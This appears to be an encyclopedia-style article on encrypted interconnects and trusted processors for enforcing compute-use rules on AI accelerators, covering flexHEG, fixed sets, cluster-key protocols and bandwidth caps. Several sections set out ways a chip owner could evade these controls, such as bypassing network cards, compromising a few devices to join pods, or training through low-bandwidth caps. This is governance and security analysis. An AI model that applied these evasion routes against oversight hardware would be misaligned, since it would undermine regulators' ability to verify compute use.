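# Encrypted interconnects between AI accelerators and trusted processors for enforcing compute-use rules

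## AI chips, the links between them, and the idea of a trusted monitor

In AI governance, an encrypted interconnect is a proposed way to check, and if necessary limit, what AI chips do by controlling the data that passes between them. These chips, called AI accelerators, are designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, and the best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. A small, auditable trusted processor would sit beside each accelerator, on the path that data must take to leave it. It would encrypt the outgoing data, hold the keys that other accelerators need to read it, and keep a record of the traffic. A verifier, such as a regulator or a rival state, could use that record to judge whether the chips' owner has kept an agreed compute-use rule, such as a cap on the number of accelerators working together or on the computation used for one model.

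Most of this technology exists only as designs and estimates, although a few parts, such as network cards that encrypt traffic, are already ordinary data-centre equipment. The main design in the literature is called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It combines a trusted processor with a secure enclosure, a physical barrier that reveals tampering or reacts to it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for starting with hardware, which is that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one party can have at a time. A few companies also dominate the supply: Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication, and ASML in manufacturing equipment. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed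 at them could leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

### How thousands of chips work on one model

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the training of Meta's Llama 3 as a typical case. Meta trained the largest version, a language model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. One H100 could not have held the model, because it has 80 gigabytes of memory and the parameters alone fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. The training took 54 days, and a single H100 would have needed more than 2,000 years to do the same work.

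Developers therefore divide the job, usually in several ways at once. They can split a large matrix multiplication so that each accelerator computes part of the answer and exchanges it with its neighbours before the next calculation starts. They can assign successive layers of the network to different accelerators, each passing its intermediate results to the next. They can also run many copies of the model in parallel on different portions of the training data. At the end of each step, the copies must pool their gradients, the corrections each has computed for the parameters, or they would become different models.

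An accelerator does no useful work while it waits for data, so the speed of the links between chips matters. Engineers can work around slow links to some extent, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. Export controls kept DeepSeek from buying H100s, so it trained its V3 model for 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a variant with about half the bandwidth on the fast links between chips. Its engineers chose a design in which only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters take part in processing each token (a word or a fragment of one), and they overlapped communication with computation.

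The same traffic is useful to a verifier. Petrie and Aarne point out that an accelerator observed in isolation may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications. The verifier has to follow the data between accelerators to find out which ones are working on the same model.

### From the chip outward

The links closest to the chip are much faster than those further away. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the model's parameters and intermediate results, sits in the same package as the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne put the traffic between an H100 and its HBM at about 3 terabytes per second. The scale-up link, which connects accelerators in one server or rack, is the next fastest. Nvidia's version, NVLink, carries 900 gigabytes per second on the H100. Traffic for the rest of the data centre leaves over PCIe, the standard connection between components inside a server, at 128 gigabytes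 per second. It then reaches a network interface controller (NIC), which connects a server or accelerator to the scale-out network that joins servers and racks across the building.

Nvidia's NVL72 rack, for example, holds 72 Blackwell accelerators, four to a tray. NVLink switches in separate trays connect each accelerator to all the others, and NICs in the accelerator trays connect to other racks by optical cable. A separate network carries storage and internet traffic, and another carries monitoring and maintenance traffic.

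The H100 went on sale in 2022 and its successors have faster links, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute figures. A device that had to inspect or encrypt all of an H100's HBM traffic would need to handle about 23 times as much data as one at the PCIe exit, and a device on NVLink about seven times as much. Commercial equipment can already handle the speeds at the outer edge. Nvidia's ConnectX-8, a NIC with built-in encryption hardware, processes up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second. The outer edge is therefore the easiest place to put a monitor, but a monitor there cannot directly observe what accelerators exchange inside the rack.

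### Keys, signatures and attestation

Cryptography can give a message confidentiality, so that someone who intercepts it cannot read it, and authenticity, so that the recipient can tell who sent it and whether anyone has altered it on the way. The proposal relies on confidentiality to make unapproved accelerators useless to a cluster, since only approved ones can decrypt its traffic. It also needs authenticity to protect the running count of computation that travels with the data, which would be worthless if the owner could change it in transit. AES-GCM, a standard cipher mode, provides both.

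In symmetric encryption, the sender and recipient use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. This is fast enough for bulk data, but the two parties must first find a way to share the key. Public-key cryptography solves that problem with a pair of keys, one that the holder publishes and one that the holder keeps private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The holder can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Public-key operations are slow, so practical systems use them briefly at the start to deliver a temporary symmetric key, called a session key, and then use that key to encrypt the traffic.

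In attestation, a hardware device signs a statement about what it is and what it is running, using a private key that is never supposed to leave the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe how attestation could help count computation. The accelerator generates its own key pair, the verifier receives the public key before any measuring begins, and the chip signs the readings of its internal meters. The verifier can then confirm that a reading came from that device. However, the signature does not prove that the meter measured correctly, and an owner who extracts the private key can sign any reading.

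### Guarding a chip from its owner

Commercial products already combine these tools as confidential computing. A company that rents accelerators from a cloud provider may not want the provider's staff to read its data or copy its model. Confidential computing isolates and encrypts the workload, and attestation lets the company check these protections before sending anything. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes flexHEG as an improved and extended form of this technology.

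The extension changes who the adversary is. Confidential computing protects a customer from the machine's operator, and the customer wants the protection to work. A compute-use rule has to hold against the party that owns and operates the accelerators and often writes the software that runs on them, so there may be nobody on site who wants to keep the mechanism intact. The owner also has the chips for years and can buy spares to practise attacks on.

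Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that current commercial designs would be secure enough for international agreements. Manufacturers typically design chips to resist weaker attackers and cut back on security testing to get new chips to market quickly, while buyers are poorly equipped to judge how secure the chips are. According to Aarne and Petrie, Nvidia did not claim in early 2025 that its confidential computing was secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

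The owner also has to accept a device that can read its traffic and perhaps stop its chips, and will worry about hidden channels for spying or sabotage. The flexHEG papers therefore require an open-source design that all sides can inspect. Even inspection may miss some weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, and they expect that similar weaknesses in a physical enclosure might be even harder to spot.

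### Proving compliance and preventing violations

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which produces evidence of what an owner has done with its accelerators, from enforcement, in which the hardware itself stops the accelerators from doing what a rule forbids. Suppose a rule caps the computation that goes into any one model. To verify compliance, the trusted processors would add up the operations that contributed to the model and sign a statement that the total is below the cap, without giving the exact figure. To enforce the cap, they would block the operation that would take the total over it. A binding commitment is a middle course in which an owner locks its own chips into a rule for a fixed period, cannot undo this, and can prove to others that it has done so.

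Enforcement depends less than verification on catching and punishing violators, but it is technically harder and gives whoever sets the rules an easy way to control the chips. The enclosure also has to do more. For verification, it only has to show afterwards that someone opened it, because a broken seal exposes the owner, whereas enforcement requires it to disable the accelerator before an attacker can get past the rule.

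It therefore matters a great deal whether the owner minds being caught. A covert adversary cheats only if it is likely to go undetected, while an overt one breaks the rules openly. Petrie and Aarne distinguish four settings that differ in the adversary's aims and means.

| Setting | Adversary | Aim | Expected means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | AI companies | Break national rules unnoticed | A small number of trusted employees, limited physical tampering |
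| Treaty verification | States | Break a treaty unnoticed | Possibly hundreds of specialists, perhaps a hand in the mechanism's design |
| Treaty enforcement | States | Break a treaty, unnoticed or openly | Possibly thousands of experts, attacks repeated across a whole fleet of chips |
| Defence of AI systems | Outside attackers, rogue employees | Steal model weights or other secrets | Compromise of as little as one device |

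The expectation that a company would tell only a few people is based on the risk of whistleblowers. The estimate may be too low, since Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which Petrie and Aarne themselves cite, involved dozens of employees.

Random inspection works best against large-scale covert cheating. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If inspectors sample a fraction *p* of all devices and an attacker has compromised *n* of them, the chance of sampling at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At that sampling rate, the chance is about 63% for a thousand compromised devices and 0.1% for a single device. The same inspections could therefore be a fair deterrent to an attacker who has to compromise many chips to run a large forbidden training job, but nearly useless against a thief who may need only one chip to copy a model's weights.

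Petrie and Aarne want the risks of cheating to outweigh the gains for most actors in most circumstances, rather than perfect security. They offer the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for imperfect but useful checks. The convention is an awkward precedent because it has no inspection regime of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while a party to it.

### How the proposal developed

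*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early detailed scheme for checking AI training through its hardware. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network's weights, which an inspector could later retrieve. Developers would keep enough records to prove how their training had produced those weights, and monitoring of the chip supply chain would stop anyone from secretly gathering a large stock of chips. The scheme's evidence came from the chips' memory, and its trusted component was each chip's own firmware.

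Two American reports from January 2024 looked more broadly at what governments might build into chips. The RAND Corporation's report introduced the "fixed set", a group of chips with fast links to each other and only a narrow connection to anything outside the group. The Center for a New American Security's report discussed licences that a chip would need to operate.

The flexHEG design followed in August 2024. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set two requirements. There had to be no technically viable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and decision-makers had to be able to change the rules without new hardware. The memo listed a trusted processor, an interlock (a component through which instructions must pass to reach the accelerator), tamper detection with self-disablement, and a power source independent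 of the mains. Its backers hoped for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

The longer interim report by Petrie and colleagues, dated 23 August 2024, included encrypted interconnect among the technical components. It also mentioned a proof of concept in progress, built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. Its makers did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. In its *Application Announcement* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, invited proposals to test whether flexHEG is feasible and to bring it closer to use.

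The three-part 2025 report commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency gave up some of flexHEG's original ambition. David Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEG, had imagined chips that would enforce agreed rules entirely by themselves, with no reports to any authority and no register of who owned them. In their overview for the report, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged this probably infeasible for early versions. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, many safety properties lack a precise definition, and nobody could justify trusting a device so completely before it had been widely used. The new plan restored physical inspections and a register of chips and their locations, and it made verification a full alternative to enforced rules.

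Also in 2025, O'Gara and colleagues published the results of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, and named encrypted interconnection as one way to verify or cap the size of a cluster. They saw weaknesses in the alternatives. Management software has information on how the whole cluster is connected, but an owner may be able to tamper with it easily. NICs and switches receive information only about the devices directly attached to them. If accelerators encrypted all their outbound traffic, whoever controlled the decryption keys could limit how many of them worked together. O'Gara and colleagues left open whether it would be best to place such a limit in the chips, the switches or the management software.

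## Where the trusted processor sits and what it can see

A trusted processor can check a rule only against data that reaches it. A sensor beside the accelerator is easy to install, but an owner may be able to feed it false data while the real data takes another route. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer an interlock, a component that traffic on the accelerator's main data path must pass through.

### How an interlock works

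In the strictest version, the interlock is the only way into or out of the accelerator. A training job needs training data, the model's parameters, results from other accelerators, and kernels, the small programs that specify the accelerator's calculations. All of these arrive at the interlock, which decrypts them if necessary and holds them briefly in a buffer (a small working memory). The trusted processor reads from the buffer and can check who sent the data and whether anyone has altered it. Approved data then goes on to the accelerator. Results leave through the interlock, which encrypts them so that only chosen recipients can read them.

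The trusted processor needs to read only some of the data. In the version that Petrie and Aarne recommend developing, dedicated circuits encrypt the whole stream, and the buffer only needs to be large enough for the trusted processor to read a small fraction of the data as it passes. A simpler version would leave encryption to other hardware and give the trusted processor only buffer access. This version would be easier to scale up to fast links, but the trusted processor would no longer control who can read the output.

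In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues say the trusted processor could hold back data, block kernels it has not approved, or limit the chip's power. They would also like it to write directly to the accelerator's memory, so that it could set the random parameters from which training normally starts. An owner could evade a cap on training computation by starting from parameters that earlier training had produced. If the trusted processor supplied the random numbers itself, it would not need to test whether the owner's were random.

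With an interlock in place, the verifier does not have to understand or trust the accelerator's internal circuits, because the evidence comes from a boundary that the trusted processor controls. Manufacturers could keep most of their designs secret, and engineers could fit similar interlocks to chips from different companies.

However, inputs and outputs alone do not prove which calculation connected them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the trusted processor repeat a random sample of the work. Multiplying two matrices of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns produces 100 million numbers, and the processor can check any one of them with about 20,000 operations, a hundred-millionth of the full job. They would like the processor to have about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, enough to recheck the work of one of the chip's 192 computing units. But the check requires access to the operation's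 inputs and result, and most intermediate results stay in the accelerator's own memory. The trusted processor's location determines whether it can read them.

### Six possible positions

The table uses the H100's bandwidths.

| Position | Traffic within reach | Bandwidth to handle | Adding it to existing hardware | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit on the accelerator die | Potentially all instructions, memory traffic and links | Up to 3 TB/s for memory | Impossible, except through new firmware for processors already on the chip | A flaw in the firmware or in a closed design |
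| Chiplet beside the die | Whatever the designers route through it | 900 GB/s for NVLink, up to 3 TB/s for memory | Requires a new chip package | Obtaining accelerators before the chiplet goes in |
| Logic in the HBM | Reads from and writes to memory | About 3 TB/s, divided among the memory stacks | Requires new memory | Keeping data in the accelerator's own caches |
| Modified NIC | Traffic to other servers and racks | Up to 128 GB/s | New card or firmware update | NVLink or a separate network |
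| Switch | Traffic between the devices attached to it | The sum of all attached links | New switch or firmware update | Cables that bypass the switch |
| Management module | Power readings, perhaps memory over PCIe | Low, because it is off the main data path | Plug-in replacement | False readings |

A circuit on the accelerator die has the best access to data, and an attacker would find it hard to alter signals that never leave the chip. Diverting unmonitored chips from the supply chain would also be harder, since every chip would leave the factory with the circuit inside. The obstacle is how long deployment would take. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the circuit to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If manufacturers began in late 2026, monitored chips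 would displace unmonitored ones between mid-2030 and late 2034.

A trusted processor could be available sooner if it used processors already on the chip. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small general-purpose cores on each of its GPUs. Some of them run the GPU System Processor, which has access to the whole chip, including its memory controllers. Nvidia could perhaps turn it into a trusted processor with a firmware update. Outsiders would find it difficult to verify what that firmware does. They also could not easily install their own, because chips with secure boot accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues still listed the suitability of existing processors as a subject for research.

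A chiplet is a separate piece of silicon in the same package as the accelerator. Auditors could inspect it more easily than a circuit buried in a closed design, and manufacturers could reuse it across accelerators. But space near the die is tight because the physical layout affects how quickly the accelerator can reach its memory. An attacker could also obtain accelerators before anyone has fitted the chiplet. As a remedy, the 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues mentions pairing the two parts cryptographically so that the accelerator will not run without its own trusted processor. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the design, Dalrymple (2025) explained that the original plan used a separate chip because the team intended to demonstrate it with a current Nvidia processor. He expected later versions to share the accelerator's die and block any code they had not checked.

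*Guaranteeable Memory*, a 2025 workshop paper by Petrie, proposed placing an open-source chiplet beneath the HBM stacks. The chiplet would observe memory traffic directly, so it could take snapshots, record instructions and repeat random parts of a calculation without relying on the main die. Several leading accelerators use standard HBM, so one design could serve them all, and an attacker would have difficulty reaching a chiplet under a memory stack. The chiplet would miss data that an accelerator keeps in its internal caches between operations. Today's HBM also has little or no programmable logic, although Petrie and Aarne report that the main manufacturers are trying to add some.

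A switch connects many accelerators, so one monitored switch could replace monitors on many chips. NVLink switches are especially interesting because they carry the traffic inside a rack that never reaches a NIC. Their high bandwidth makes them difficult to monitor. If 72 accelerators each used the H100's full NVLink speed, the nine switches of an NVL72 rack would have to handle a combined 65 terabytes per second or so, and Blackwell's links are faster still. An owner could also add cables or bridging devices that bypass the switch. Google's TPUs connect to one another in a grid instead of through a central hub, so monitoring switches would suit them less well.

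Management modules are the easiest to install. The Datacenter Secure Control Module is a standard plug-in board that handles monitoring and security for a server, and an operator can replace it without changing the motherboard. It already receives power readings, and engineers might be able to configure it to read HBM over PCIe. But because the board is off the main data path, an attacker could falsify its readings more easily.

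### The network card and the 72-accelerator rack

Petrie and Aarne consider the NIC the most promising component for outside developers to modify. It already sits on the route between servers, and current NICs contain encryption hardware and programmable processors. An operator can also change the NIC without changing the accelerator, as Amazon does by fitting its own NICs to its NVL72 racks. Amazon's Nitro cards use their position on the route between servers to keep customers' virtual machines apart. Nitro is a useful engineering precedent, but Amazon controls the cards, whereas a card that enforces a compute-use rule would have to withstand attacks by the data centre's operator.

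Developing a trusted processor for a network interface card (NIC) seems to require modest effort for a project of this kind. Petrie and Aarne estimate two to four person-years to assess existing NICs and 10 to 40 person-years to design an open-source trusted processor that could go inside one. Deployment may be harder, because the large cloud companies already manage and encrypt their networks with their own protocols and custom hardware. Petrie and Aarne expect replacing these systems to be possible but costly.

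A more basic weakness is that NVLink traffic inside an NVL72 rack bypasses the NICs. The NICs can record the gradients that racks exchange during a large training run, but not how the accelerators within a rack divide the work, or even whether they are running one job or 72. A job that fits within a rack may produce no traffic between racks until it finishes.

Earlier training runs give a rough idea of how much an owner could do within a single rack. If a Blackwell accelerator does 2.5 times the work of an H100 or H800, one rack would take about 13 years to repeat Meta's training of Llama 3 and about 21 months to repeat DeepSeek's training of V3. Adapting an existing model or running one for users needs much less computation. A NIC would therefore probably catch the very largest training runs but could miss many smaller jobs that a rule might also cover.

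Data can also bypass the monitored card without using NVLink. The NICs between racks would miss whatever enters or leaves through the separate storage and internet network. The accelerators also receive their kernels from a CPU on the same circuit board, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a malicious CPU could send unlogged instructions to a compliant AI chip. So a modified NIC isn't the accelerator's only entrance, which the strict version of the interlock requires it to be.

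Direct memory access, which lets one device read another's memory without going through the CPU, could recover some of the missing information. Nvidia supports it for other companies' devices. A trusted processor in the NIC could use it to read parameters, gradients and intermediate results from the HBM, and then repeat a sample of the calculations. It could also compare the memories of two accelerators, since a block of data sent from one to the other over NVLink should appear in both.

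The NIC can sample the memory, but it cannot track every read and write. An H100's PCIe link has only about 4% of the bandwidth of its HBM. Copying all 80 gigabytes over that link would take at least 0.6 seconds. In that time the accelerator could read or write about 1.9 terabytes, more than 20 times the memory's capacity, so the copy would mix old and new contents unless the accelerator paused.

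The readings may also be false. They pass through several components on their way to the NIC, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner may be able to fake them. As of early 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing also blocked other companies' devices from reading accelerator memory, so Nvidia might have to modify that feature. In their research plan, Petrie and Aarne leave open how easily an owner could fake the record of a whole workload with genuine network traffic but false memory readings, and whether moving the trusted processor to the HBM or the accelerator would make the system much more secure.

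Another approach is to put the whole rack inside one secure enclosure and treat it as the black box. NVLink traffic would stay inside, and interlocks on every cable leaving the rack could control other traffic. A verifier could assume that all 72 accelerators had contributed to every result. That assumption would guard against undercounting, but it would greatly overstate the computation behind a small job that shared the rack with others. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to develop, although an attacker who defeated one would gain access to every accelerator inside.

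### What five kinds of data reveal

Petrie and Aarne list five kinds of data that a trusted processor could use: memory contents, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power consumption. To compare the strengths of each kind, suppose an owner declares that its accelerators are answering users' queries when they are really training a model.

Memory snapshots would give the most direct evidence. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers queries and change while it trains, so two snapshots taken at different times could expose the false declaration. Snapshots can also test claims about the model's architecture, such as the size of its layers. The trusted processor would need the location of the relevant data, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that owners declare which memory locations or data packets hold the model's weights, its training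 data and its users' data.

Instructions show which operations the accelerator has received. Training requires kernels that compute gradients, which are not needed to answer queries. This evidence is useful only if the trusted processor can monitor all instructions and the accelerator carries them out faithfully.

Network traffic shows which accelerators are working together. Pooling gradients during training produces large, regular exchanges, while user queries would normally produce a different pattern. Traffic reveals much less about a job that runs on a single accelerator or, if the monitor is in the NIC, within a single rack.

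Performance counters are meters inside the chip that record floating-point operations, memory access, link use and similar activity. They come closest to measuring what a cap on computation limits. But they might not distinguish training from answering queries, and the verifier would have to trust the accelerator to report the readings accurately.

Power consumption is difficult to falsify without physically modifying the equipment. Changes in power over time may help to identify the type of workload, but a verifier cannot tell from them which model is running. An owner could waste electricity to disguise what a chip was doing, but a large calculation would still require electricity, so a verifier who knew the chip's efficiency could put an upper limit on the amount of computation.

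Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several independent sources, because an attacker would then have to falsify all of them consistently. Sources that come from the same accelerator may not be independent, since a compromised accelerator might supply false memory contents and false counter readings at the same time. A power meter outside the chip or passive taps that copy traffic from the network cables would provide a better check on either.

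### Prototypes

Engineers have so far built only a small part of this system. The proof of concept under way in August 2024 had an open-source hardware and software stack, and the AI processor accounted for most of its cost. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an article on hardware-based AI governance, reports a successful demonstration of an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024. It also says flexHEG projects received about $4 million that month from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

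Petrie and Aarne describe an existing prototype that measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution from the outside. They give no figures for how accurately it identified workloads. Because the prototype is an external sensor, it could be used to test whether power readings are useful, but not whether a trusted processor can read, encrypt and block traffic at the speed of a real accelerator.

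The plans published later in 2025 had not reached the prototype stage. Petrie's HBM chiplet was a proposal. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues recommended developing an open-source trusted processor, possibly by extending OpenTitan or Caliptra, which are open designs for security hardware. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has called for a publicly backed research programme to develop hardware-based verification.

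Network hardware with some of the necessary functions is further along. Research laboratories already have programmable cards that can encrypt and inspect traffic on its way to a GPU, although their makers designed them for other purposes. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia announced BlueField Astra, a security and control system for Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell platform. Nvidia says Astra lets cloud providers extend their control into the network that connects accelerators. A trusted processor based on a network interface card would sit close to the same place. However, the cloud provider would control Astra, and under a compute-use rule the provider may be the party that the verifier needs to check.

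## How encrypted clusters are formed and their size limited

Whoever distributes the keys to an encrypted cluster can find out which accelerators are supposed to work together, and can keep others out. Petrie and Aarne propose a seven-step protocol for distributing the keys, called encrypted cluster formation. The protocol uses standard cryptography but exists only as a design.

### The seven steps

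1. The operator declares a graph of the planned network. It lists which devices may send data to which others and gives each device a unique ID.
2. The trusted processor at each node reads the graph and lists the devices to which its own accelerator needs to send data.
3. It looks up the public keys of those devices, either by asking an outside governance system for approval or by consulting a table stored locally.
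4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption circuit on the accelerator's outgoing path.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each recipient's public key, which is called wrapping the key, and sends out the copies.
6. Each recipient unwraps the session keys with its private key. It can also check that it has approval to communicate with the senders.
7. It loads the approved keys into the decryption circuit on its incoming path.

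Suppose accelerators A, B and C are in the declared graph and D, which is plugged into the same switch, is not. A's trusted processor wraps its session key for B and C only, so D may still receive A's traffic but cannot read it. D also cannot contribute results, because B and C hold no key for anything D sends and their interlocks would reject it. This works only if all traffic passes through an interlock. NVLink traffic bypasses the network card, so a trusted processor there could control only which racks work together.

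How much outsiders learn about a cluster depends on how its trusted processors look up public keys. If they must ask a governance system for approval, that system receives the cluster's layout before the job starts. It can refuse a connection, or attach a time or bandwidth limit to the certificate it sends back with the keys. It doesn't need to see the data. If the processors use a local table instead, nobody outside has to know about the job, which suits sites with no internet connection. The processors could still apply a size limit written into their firmware, but a verifier would have to rely on what they reported afterwards.

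The local table also needs protection, because an attacker who could add a false entry might get session keys wrapped for a computer that has no trusted processor. The manufacturer would normally supply the table, and Nvidia already supports something similar for checking attestations offline. For an agreement between states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring device manufacturing publish its own table, so that third parties can compare them.

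### One key for each sender

Each accelerator uses a single session key for all its recipients, because AI jobs often send the same data to many accelerators at once. The accelerator can then encrypt the data once, and the network can copy the result to each recipient. If each pair had a separate key, an accelerator sending the same gradients to 64 partners would have to encrypt them 64 times.

The drawback is that anyone who can decrypt with a symmetric key can also encrypt with it. An attacker who extracts the keys from one node with 64 partners can read everything those 64 accelerators broadcast, including data meant for other recipients, and can forge messages that appear to come from any of them. In a cluster where every accelerator sends to every other, one compromised node would expose all the traffic. Separate keys for each pair would limit the exposure to the compromised node's own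 traffic.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a partial remedy for forgery. Each sender would periodically use its private key to sign a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of what it had sent so far. The other nodes lack that key, so the next signature would reveal a forged message. Recipients might already have used the message by then, and lost packets could raise false alarms unless the designers handled them carefully. The signatures would not stop an attacker from reading the traffic.

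An ordinary switch only forwards data, so it can pass along encrypted traffic without holding any keys. Some switches also do arithmetic, which creates a further difficulty. Nvidia's SHARP technology, for example, lets a switch add up the gradients from many accelerators and send back the total, which greatly reduces traffic. A switch cannot add gradients encrypted with AES-GCM, so it would need to be a trusted node with its own trusted processor, and would decrypt the incoming gradients, add them and encrypt the total. It would then hold the keys of every accelerator that used it, and would need at least as much physical protection as they do. An operator could avoid this by turning the feature off and accepting slower training.

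### How many keys a large cluster needs

The number of wrapped keys depends on how many partners each accelerator has. If 100,000 accelerators all send data to one another, each must wrap its session key 99,999 times, for a total of about 10 billion wraps. With 64 partners each, the total is 6.4 million. The work is spread across all the trusted processors, so the delay depends on the load on each. At an assumed 1,000 public-key operations a second, wrapping would take 100 seconds in the all-to-all case and less than a tenth of a second with 64 partners. Unwrapping the incoming keys would add more time.

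Large training jobs need the fastest links only within fairly small groups, so most would be closer to the less demanding case. Petrie and Aarne note that a central approval service could reduce the amount of public-key cryptography in very large all-to-all clusters. But if that service distributed the session keys itself, it could also decrypt the traffic, which many owners would not accept.

One of the schemes that O'Gara and colleagues describe is an adjustable cap. Each chip would have a cryptographic ID and a maximum number of chips it could communicate with, and only a trusted body such as a regulator could raise that maximum. A weakness of this scheme is that limiting each chip's partners does not limit the size of the cluster. In a network of 100,000 accelerators with 64 partners each, data can get from any accelerator to any other in a few hops. To limit the whole cluster, the trusted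 processors have to agree on its full membership.

Petrie and colleagues included a check on cluster size in their 2024 interim report. Before forming a cluster, the chips confirm with one another that they have the same list of members. They then add up the members' computing speeds and check that the total is under the permitted maximum.

### The fixed set

A cluster limit also has to stop an owner from joining several permitted clusters together. The narrow outside connection in the "fixed set" is meant to prevent this. The fixed set idea comes from RAND's January 2024 report, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, in which Gabriel Kulp and colleagues looked for technical features that would justify exempting certain chips from US export controls. The idea is still part of the export debate, and the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a collection of American policy proposals, lists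 selling chips in fixed sets and restricting their bandwidth as possible conditions for export.

Large data centres already have a similar layout. According to the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, builders of clusters with 100,000 accelerators divide them into islands, with high bandwidth inside each island and less between them, because the optical equipment to connect everything at full speed is too expensive. A fixed set would be smaller than these islands and have a far slower link to the outside, and the owner could not change its size or link speed.

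O'Gara and colleagues discuss a version in which each chip is authorised at the factory to connect only to the other chips in its pod. The chips test for altered firmware or extra connections and shut down if they find any. A permanent list of members is awkward because accelerators often break. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, more than half of them due to faults in the accelerators or their memory. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how an owner could replace a broken chip without also being able to add extra ones.

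Petrie and colleagues proposed a more flexible version for small users. By default, their chips would communicate only at very low bandwidth, but an owner could ask a group of them to form a cluster below the size limit. Such clusters would be exempt from all other rules. The bandwidth cap could apply to the average over several days, letting an owner move data in quickly at the start of a job and out at the end. Backups could travel at full speed if only the same cluster could decrypt them. The trusted processor might also lift the cap for a job that a regulator had signed, such as running a model already known to be safe.

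A simpler form, the fixed set, needs no new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests pods of, for example, 128 accelerators. Special network equipment would restrict each pod's outside links, and inspectors and cameras would check that nobody adds cables. The inspectors would not need access to the owner's code. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) estimates that fixed sets need less than a year of research and flexHEG several years, but it rates fixed sets' resistance to tampering as medium and flexHEG's as high.

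### Ways across the boundary

An attacker can join two pods by compromising only a few of their accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues point out that each pod can train its own copy of the model and average its gradients internally, and the compromised devices can then send the averages between pods. At the inspection rate of one device in a thousand mentioned earlier, inspectors would have a 0.2% chance of sampling at least one of two compromised devices. If those devices had the 100 gigabytes per second of bandwidth of a modern network card, they could transfer all the gradients of a 400-billion-parameter model in 8 seconds.

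The owner might also avoid the restricted links between accelerators by sending data through the CPU over PCIe. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to slow training, and suggest adding delay to PCIe connections to slow it further. Restricting only NVLink would leave this route open, but an interlock covering every connection out of the accelerator would close it.

### What a bandwidth cap would stop

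Even without tampering, the permitted bandwidth may be enough for training. The gradients for 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 800 gigabytes, so one exchange through a cap of 1 gigabyte per second would take 800 seconds. A training step on a batch of 16 million tokens takes about 6 seconds on 16,000 H100s that each perform about 400 trillion operations per second. Exchanging gradients after every step would leave the accelerators idle more than 99% of the time. If the owner compressed the gradients 100-fold, the exchange would take 8 seconds, and the accelerators would be working over 40% of the time.

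The owner can also exchange data less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, in which each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups pool their changes. In the main experiment, eight groups did this every 500 steps and matched the quality of ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

The table applies three caps to the same model. The times are for sending one copy of the data, but the usual pooling methods send about twice as much, so real exchanges could take up to twice as long.

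| Cap on each pod | 800 GB after every step (6 seconds of work) | 400 GB after 100 steps (10 minutes of work) | 8 GB after 500 steps (50 minutes of work) | Loading a new 810 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 8 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 18 hours | 9 hours | 11 minutes | 18 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 74 days | 37 days | 18 hours | 75 days |

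A cap of 1 gigabyte per second would stop ordinary training but do little against training methods that communicate less. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, a pod of 128 H100s would need more than 23 years to repeat the training of Llama 3, but a hundred such pods could do it in nearly five months even if they spent 40% of their time waiting for data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore goes too far in calling it infeasible for a pod with restricted links to join a larger run, since that depends on how low the cap is.

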